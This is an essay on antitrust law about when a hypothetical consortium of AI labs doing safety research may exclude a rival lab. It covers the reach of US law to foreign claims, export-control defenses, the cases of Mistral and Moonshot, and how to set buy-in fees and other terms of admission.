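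The members could probably keep the developer out of a venture that publishes its work, because the developer would lose little by being excluded. If they keep their techniques private and the developer can prove harm to competition, a flat ban would probably fail at the third step of the rule of reason, because rules on handling confidential findings are an obvious, less restrictive alternative. The members would be more likely to win if they could show that such rules had failed, for instance if attackers had already learned a protected technique from a released model. They would also have a good case for excluding an applicant that had leaked other companies' secrets.

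### Which foreign losses US law covers

A foreign lab must also show that US antitrust law covers its losses. The territorial limit in the *Associated Press* decree applied only to that case. The general rule comes from the Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act of 1982 (*Conduct involving trade or commerce with foreign nations*, 2024).

Under this Act, the Sherman Act does not cover conduct involving trade with foreign nations, except for import trade, unless the conduct passes two tests:

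1. It has a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable effect" on trade within the United States, on imports, or on the business of an exporter in the United States.
2. That effect gives rise to a claim under the Sherman Act.

If the only such effect is on exports, the Sherman Act covers only injury to export business in the United States.

Congress was mainly thinking of American exporters. A report by the U.S. House of Representatives (1982) explained that companies saw antitrust law as a barrier to exporting jointly, and that courts disagreed about how far the law reached abroad. But the Act also limits foreign companies, which can usually sue in America only over harm connected to American commerce.

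In *F. Hoffmann-La Roche Ltd. v. Empagran S.A.* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2004), companies that had bought vitamins abroad sued in the United States over a worldwide price-fixing agreement. The Court assumed that the agreement had also raised American prices, but that the foreign buyers' losses did not depend on that increase. It held that the Sherman Act did not cover their claims, partly because American courts should avoid interfering with other countries' regulation of their own markets. The Court left open whether the Act would cover foreign losses that did depend on the effects in America.

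Statoil, a Norwegian oil company, had already lost a similar case. It claimed that a conspiracy had made it overpay for heavy-lift barges in the North Sea. The trial judge dismissed the claim because the losses came from projects in Norwegian waters, and the appeals court agreed (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, 2001). According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the appeals court's rule excludes injuries that occur overseas and arise from effects in a foreign market.

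Suppose the rejected French lab loses $20 million in sales to American customers and $35 million in Europe. It could sue in the United States over the $20 million, because those sales are either imports or American domestic trade, depending on how the lab sells. It probably could not recover the $35 million in an American court unless it showed that the harm in America caused the European losses, for example because global companies choose one AI supplier for all their offices in New York. It could also complain to the European Commission.

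A lab with few American customers has a harder case. Appeals courts disagree about how direct the effect on American trade must be. The Ninth Circuit requires the effect to follow immediately from the conduct, and *The FTAIA's "Domestic Effects" Exception* defends that strict interpretation. Other courts require only a reasonably close causal connection. A lab that had already lost American customers might satisfy either rule, but one that only hoped to enter the American market might not satisfy even the looser one.

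### When export controls justify a refusal

If American export controls forbid the members to share their research with a foreign lab, they have a strong defense for excluding it. Felstead argues in the 2025 paper that labs do not violate antitrust law if they pause development because a law requires them to. The same reasoning should apply to a law that forbids them to share a technique, because each lab would have to refuse even if the others wanted to admit the applicant.

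This defense applies only to what the law forbids. US export controls generally do not cover research that is already public, so they would rarely justify withholding the venture's published papers. Sharing a technique may require a license for one country but not for another. If the members could get a license but agreed among themselves not to apply, the exclusion would be their own choice. The same would be true if an official asked them to keep a company out without issuing a legal order.

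Export controls can also change quickly, as the 18-day controls on Anthropic's models showed. A venture that excluded a foreign lab because of such controls would need another reason to keep excluding it once they ended. Its rules should therefore refer to the controls in force at the time, not to a fixed list of nationalities.

The members could not punish a company themselves for breaking the law. In the Indiana case, the U.S. Supreme Court said that competitors may not collude to stop a practice just because it may be unlawful. It cited a 1941 decision on the Fashion Originators' Guild, a group of dress designers who refused to sell to shops that also sold copies of their designs. The designers said the copying was illegal, but the Court still condemned their boycott.

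### Mistral and Moonshot

Mistral is a French company that releases the weights of many of its models. Its nationality alone would not justify excluding it from a safety research venture, because being French does not affect its ability to contribute or protect confidential information. The members might need an export license to share some material with it, but they could apply for one or withhold only that material.

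The venture should therefore treat Mistral as it would an American developer of the same size that releases weights. If the venture publishes its work, it could probably refuse to admit Mistral. It would be at serious legal risk if it kept useful techniques for its members alone, or refused to test Mistral's models for a certificate that customers demanded. Mistral's American claim would fail if it had no American sales to lose, though it might still have a European one. The members would have a good defense if the government had denied them a license to share the material central to the venture's work with Mistral, or if Mistral had failed a security audit that every member had to pass.

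Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, would have a much weaker claim to admission. Just Security reports that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has said Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop its Kimi K3 model. If that is true, the members have reason not to trust Moonshot with their confidential findings. They may also worry about the Chinese government, because a 2017 law requires Chinese organizations to support state intelligence work. A court could accept both concerns as reasons to protect the venture's secrets, even if no export control applied.

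An accusation by an official is not proof, however, so the members should give Moonshot a chance to answer it. They should also limit their agreement to the venture. Each lab can decide on its own to stop selling to Moonshot. If the labs agreed not to supply any cloud company that hosts Kimi, they would be doing much the same as the dress designers.

The members could probably keep Moonshot out of a venture that shares private techniques. That could change if Moonshot disproved the accusation of copying and the government allowed the members to share the research with it. It could also change if the members had admitted another company with a similar record of copying, since that would suggest they were not really worried about secrets.

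The venture would find it harder to defend refusing to test Moonshot's models than refusing to share techniques. A short report on whether a model passed need not reveal how the tests work. Chinese labs often release their models' weights, so the venture could download a model and test it without giving the developer any confidential information. American customers deciding whether to use a cheap Chinese model would have good reason to want the results. The venture would have to refuse, however, if export controls barred it from providing even this service.

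## The terms on which a venture would have to admit a rival

Suppose a court decides that the five labs in the invented venture broke the law by turning away a sixth. It would then have to decide what they owe that lab. Past orders and settlements have given outsiders very different things:

| Case | What outsiders gained | Price |
|---|---|---|
| St. Louis terminals (1912) | A choice between joint ownership and use | Reasonable, and close to what the owners paid |
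| Associated Press (1945) | An end to their competitors' power over admission | None set |
| Otter Tail (1971 decree) | Wholesale power, and use of the lines to carry it | Compensatory rates that a regulator could review |
| Atlanta listing service (1984 settlement) | Full use of the service, with an option to buy a share | Equal charges for each use, and a ceiling on the share price |
| Visa and MasterCard (2003) | Freedom for member banks to issue rival cards | None set |

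The Associated Press remedy would be the easiest to write, but all five labs compete with the applicant, so it would leave nobody to decide on the application. Someone would therefore have to write actual terms of admission.

The Atlanta settlement is a useful model because it is detailed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* explains that the listing service had required applicants to have closed sales on 240 homes in its area within two years. They also had to win the votes of at least 75% of the active shareholders, or 85% if they wanted to become shareholders. Under the settlement, the service had to admit any broker who had an active state license, faced no proceedings that might take that license away, accepted the service's lawful rules and paid its charges.

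Full membership may not be the remedy that best protects competition. Balto points out that forcing a powerful venture to admit a rival makes the venture more powerful and gives competitors another chance to exchange sensitive information. If a network of cash machines had a payment system that nobody could duplicate, Balto might let an outsider use the system but not the network's brand, so that the two would keep competing in other ways. A court could similarly order the labs to sell test reports to the sixth lab and leave the sixth lab's researchers to work independently.

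Withholding the brand would make less sense for a safety certificate. A developer whose model has passed the tests gains little if it can't tell customers so, and telling them does not weaken the certificate as long as every model has to meet the same standard.

### Three ways to set the buy-in fee

The venture has spent $300 million over three years, with $60 million from each founder. Suppose the sixth lab has annual revenue of $600 million, which is 2% of what all six labs earn together. It will pay its share of future costs, but the founders also want a buy-in fee for the work already done. They could calculate it in at least three ways:

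| Method | Fee | Each founder's part, if they divide it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share of past spending (one-sixth) | $50 million | $10 million |
| The Associated Press formula (10% of past spending) | $30 million | $6 million |
| Share based on revenue (2% of past spending) | $6 million | $1.2 million |

The equal share is appealing because all six labs will have paid $50 million once the founders get their refunds. But the founders have had up to three years' use of the research, and some of it is now out of date. If safety research loses half its value each year, the first year's $100 million of work is now worth $25 million, and the second year's is worth $50 million. The third year's work is new and still worth $100 million. The total is $175 million, and a sixth of that is about $29 million.

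The founders will also want a reward for the risk they took, and Balto agrees that a latecomer's fair share must reflect that risk. If the project had an even chance of failing, they might want to double the fee to $58 million. That is probably too much, because the risk fell as the work went on. If the first year's results showed that the project would succeed, only that year's spending was at serious risk. Doubling the remaining value of that spending from $25 million to $50 million raises the total to $200 million and the fee to about $33 million.

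So $30 million is a defensible price for full membership on these assumptions, but the Associated Press formula produces that figure by coincidence, because it doesn't account for the age of the work. After ten years of spending at the same rate, the formula would produce a fee of $100 million, while a sixth of the research's remaining value would be about $33 million.

The revenue-based fee of $6 million is harder to impose on the founders, because they did not split their own costs in proportion to revenue. A founder with 5% of the group's revenue paid $60 million, when a revenue-based share would have been $15 million. That founder could fairly object to a newcomer getting the same rights on much better terms.

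A venture could still choose to charge by size. Natcast's *NSTC Membership Fees* (2024) lists prices for a semiconductor research consortium in the United States. At the lowest of three price levels, a company with less than $10 million in revenue paid $2,000 and one with more than $50 billion paid $150,000. Fees were based on the revenue of a member's ultimate parent, so a large company could not get a lower fee by joining through a small subsidiary. The largest companies paid only 75 times as much as the smallest, although they had at least 5,000 times the revenue.

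In its decision on the Columbus listing service, the Fifth Circuit suggested a way to use both kinds of fee. Relying on the St. Louis case, it said the service could offer ownership on reasonable terms but must also offer membership without ownership. The membership fee could cover the cost of starting service to the new member, plus a "pro rata contribution" to maintenance, development and reasonable reserves. The service could limit some rights, such as a seat on the board, to owners. The court did not say whether "pro rata" meant an equal share or a share based on size. For the sixth lab, the two differ by $44 million before depreciation. One sensible reading of the decision would let the lab pay $6 million to use the research without a vote, or about $30 million to become a full member.

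Who receives the money also matters. If the founders divide $30 million, each gets $6 million. If the venture uses it to reduce the next year's dues for all six members, the sixth lab gets $5 million back and pays a net $25 million. Payments to the founders will remind a court of the Associated Press, whose fee went to the newcomer's competitors. They are easier to defend if the amount is based on what the founders spent and what the work is still worth.

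### When the fee is really a refusal

A high fee is not necessarily a refusal to admit a rival, since good research can be expensive. But the Fifth Circuit warned that a large fee unrelated to costs may create "a strong inference" that the members meant it as a barrier. The inference would be stronger if the founders set the fee after learning who had applied, or charged closer competitors more.

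Comparing the entry fee with what the venture pays a departing member helps show whether the fee is reasonable. If a departing founder would get $10 million for its share, the others could hardly charge a newcomer $50 million for an identical one. A price of $30 million in both cases would be much more believable.

Even a fair price can keep out a lab that is short of cash. The Atlanta settlement let brokers pay for a share in five annual installments. On the same schedule, the sixth lab would make five payments of $6 million, before interest, each equal to 1% of its current annual revenue. The settlement also capped the price at $25,000, partly because the existing owners could otherwise have built up the service's assets until newcomers couldn't afford a share. If the parties could not agree on the price, a court could follow the St. Louis decree and admit the lab while they argued. The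 lab might pay the $6 million it agreed it owed and put up security for the other $44 million the founders wanted.

### Terms other than price

The founders could set a fair fee and still keep the sixth lab out with other conditions, such as asking it to contribute research. SEMATECH, another American semiconductor consortium, relied heavily on such help from its members. About 60% of its technical staff were on loan from member companies, typically for two years, according to GAO's *Federal Research* (1992).

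If each founder lends the safety venture 20 researchers, it can ask the same of the sixth lab. A smaller lab may not have 20 to spare, so the venture should let any member send fewer and pay the difference. It should also value everyone's researchers on the same scale. The requirement becomes discriminatory if the newcomer must supply something that only the founders have, such as an unreleased model above a certain size, when another contribution would be as useful. The Atlanta settlement let the listing service require a reasonable number of unpaid hours of administrative work, as long as the requirement did not discriminate against members who owned no share or who also used a competing service.

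A security audit is neutral if an outside auditor holds every member to the same specific standards and gives all of them the same time to fix problems, but it is discriminatory if the founders exempt themselves because they joined before the rule existed. Vague standards make discrimination easier. The Columbus listing service required a "favorable business reputation," which could have let members keep out a broker they thought was not aggressive enough. A broker who was a director when the service adopted the requirement testified that each member had to define it according to conscience.

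The Fifth Circuit thought the service could probably leave questions of fitness to the state, which licensed brokers and investigated complaints. AI labs have no comparable license. A court would therefore have to give the venture more freedom to write its own security standards, or tell it to adopt those of an outside body.

Confidentiality rules should bind every member for the same length of time and protect the newcomer's secrets as well as the founders'. The sixth lab could fairly complain if it had to disclose every known flaw in its models on joining, while the founders had to report only new ones. The rules should also bar members from discussing prices and release dates within the venture, since admitting another competitor gives them one more rival to coordinate with.

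Some findings may be too dangerous to share with every member. The venture could put them in a separate tier, open to any member with strong enough security. A finding's danger should determine whether it goes in that tier. If 40 of the tier's 50 findings were harmless techniques that make models more attractive to customers, the founders would be using secrecy to keep the most valuable research for themselves. A member with access to less of the research should pay less.

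A venture can often limit how members use its research instead of excluding a rival. Hovenkamp thinks that when a venture fears free riding, it should usually restrict how members use its intellectual property and leave them free to compete outside it. A rule that bars all members from using another's flaw reports to attack that member's models or embarrass it in advertisements would be neutral. But barring the newcomer from using the research in products that compete with the founders' would defeat the purpose of admitting it.

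A rule can apply to everyone but hurt only one competitor. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (1990) against a listing service in Cape Girardeau, Missouri, alleged that the service's members turned away a discount real estate firm in March 1988. It alleged that they also banned one another at that time from offering a discount service in which sellers could show their homes without an agent present. The ban applied to every member, but it protected them all from the discounter's kind of competition. A rule that members may run models only on their own computers would similarly hurt open-weight developers.

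Voting rules can discriminate too. If the sixth lab pays for full membership, it should get the same vote as a founder. Major decisions could require four votes out of six, even though the founders might then outvote the newcomer. But if major decisions required the votes of four founders, the newcomer's vote would have no effect on them.

The members also need a way to expel a lab that leaks secrets or stops paying. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, Associated Press members had a much broader power to expel a newspaper, in their "absolute discretion," for any reason they considered damaging to the association. With that power, the founders could admit the sixth lab, collect $30 million and expel it a year later. Neutral rules would list the grounds for expulsion, apply them to founders too, and require a refund of what the membership was still worth. If research loses half its value each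 year, the refund after one year would be about $15 million, less any damage the lab had caused.

### What the venture could offer instead of membership

Prompt publication is the simplest substitute, because the venture doesn't have to set a price or audit anyone. If research loses half its value each year, outsiders who receive it after 60 days still get about 89% of its original value, while those who wait two years get 25%. But publication won't work for secret test questions or unfixed flaws, which may be what a rejected lab most needs.

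The venture could sell test reports under the terms of the Atlanta settlement. The listing service there had to charge owners and non-owners the same for each use. It could cover its costs, keep reasonable reserves and pay its owners a limited return, but it had to refund any surplus to members in proportion to what they had paid. In the U.S. Department of Justice's example, a service that collects $750,000 and has costs of $600,000 may pay its owners $51,020 and must refund the remaining $98,980.

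The owners' return was close to the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills. That may be fair for an established listing service, but it would not compensate anyone for the risk of funding research that might fail. The safety venture's founders could reasonably ask for a higher return on the money they spent developing the tests.

A license to the venture's private techniques would need a different kind of price, because a lab that has learned a technique can use it as often as it likes. The venture could charge a single fee based on development costs, or a percentage of the licensee's revenue. A small lab could more easily afford the percentage, but it would then pay the venture part of the revenue from every sale it won from the founders. A license leaves the founders in control of what the venture studies, so it is better suited to a lab that wants existing techniques than to one whose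 safety problems differ from the founders'.

Some outsiders mainly need regular contact with the venture. GAO describes a separate organization that acted as a liaison between SEMATECH and 138 American suppliers of chipmaking equipment. A similar body could send smaller labs urgent warnings and collect reports from them without giving them votes or access to all the venture's information.

Having an independent panel decide on admission would remove the founders' conflict of interest, but it would not fix bad criteria. If the rules require $1 billion in revenue, the panel will reject the sixth lab just as the founders would. The panel's independence depends on who appoints its members and whether the founders can dismiss them.

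Giving written reasons and allowing an appeal would burden the venture even less. If the Atlanta service doubted that an applicant qualified, it had to say so in writing and let the applicant respond with information. This helps when the venture has made a mistake, such as misreading an audit. It doesn't help a lab that the rules exclude on purpose, or one that applies during a freeze on new members. The settlement banned such freezes, which treat all applicants alike but still protect existing members from new competition.

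### Could a court supervise all this?

In *Trinko*, the Supreme Court warned that courts are badly placed to set the terms on which rivals deal, and the Atlanta settlement gives that warning some support. The settlement allowed the listing service's owners a return of 130% of the Treasury bill rate on one part of their capital and 100% on the rest. The court also kept the power to raise the $25,000 ceiling if inflation made it unrealistic. These terms were for a service that mainly circulated lists of houses for sale. Safety research changes much faster, and a judge would know less about it.

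The usual reply is that a court can bar the members from imposing terms on a rival that they haven't accepted themselves. A judge can see that the founders have never had a security audit without knowing what a good one contains. The same goes for annual dues, confidentiality periods and votes. The court also doesn't have to foresee every evasion. In the Associated Press case, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that the trial court had kept jurisdiction and could act if the decree proved too weak.

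But the founders can choose terms that cost them less than they cost a newcomer. Suppose every member pays $20 million a year in dues, and the venture buys $15 million of computing power from each founder at a generous price. Much of the founders' money comes back to them, while the sixth lab, which has no data centers, gets nothing back. A court would have to examine the venture's purchases as well as its dues to see the difference.

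The reply fails more seriously when the applicant is unlike any member. Suppose the founders let one another test their models before release. A university laboratory might have excellent researchers but no model to offer in return. An open-weight developer might release its models as soon as it finishes them, so the founders can already test them for free. Equal treatment might mean excusing these applicants from the exchange, charging them money, or refusing to let them test the founders' models. The members' own terms don't show which is right, because no member has ever paid cash for this access.

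Prices paid outside the venture, such as what labs pay independent testing companies, might help. A court could also suggest arbitration in which each side names a figure and the arbitrator must choose one. Founders who demanded $50 million would risk getting $6 million, so both sides would have a reason to be realistic. If neither method worked, a court might just strike down the discriminatory rules, as in the Associated Press case. The parties would then have to negotiate, and an applicant with little to offer the founders might win its case but still not be admitted.
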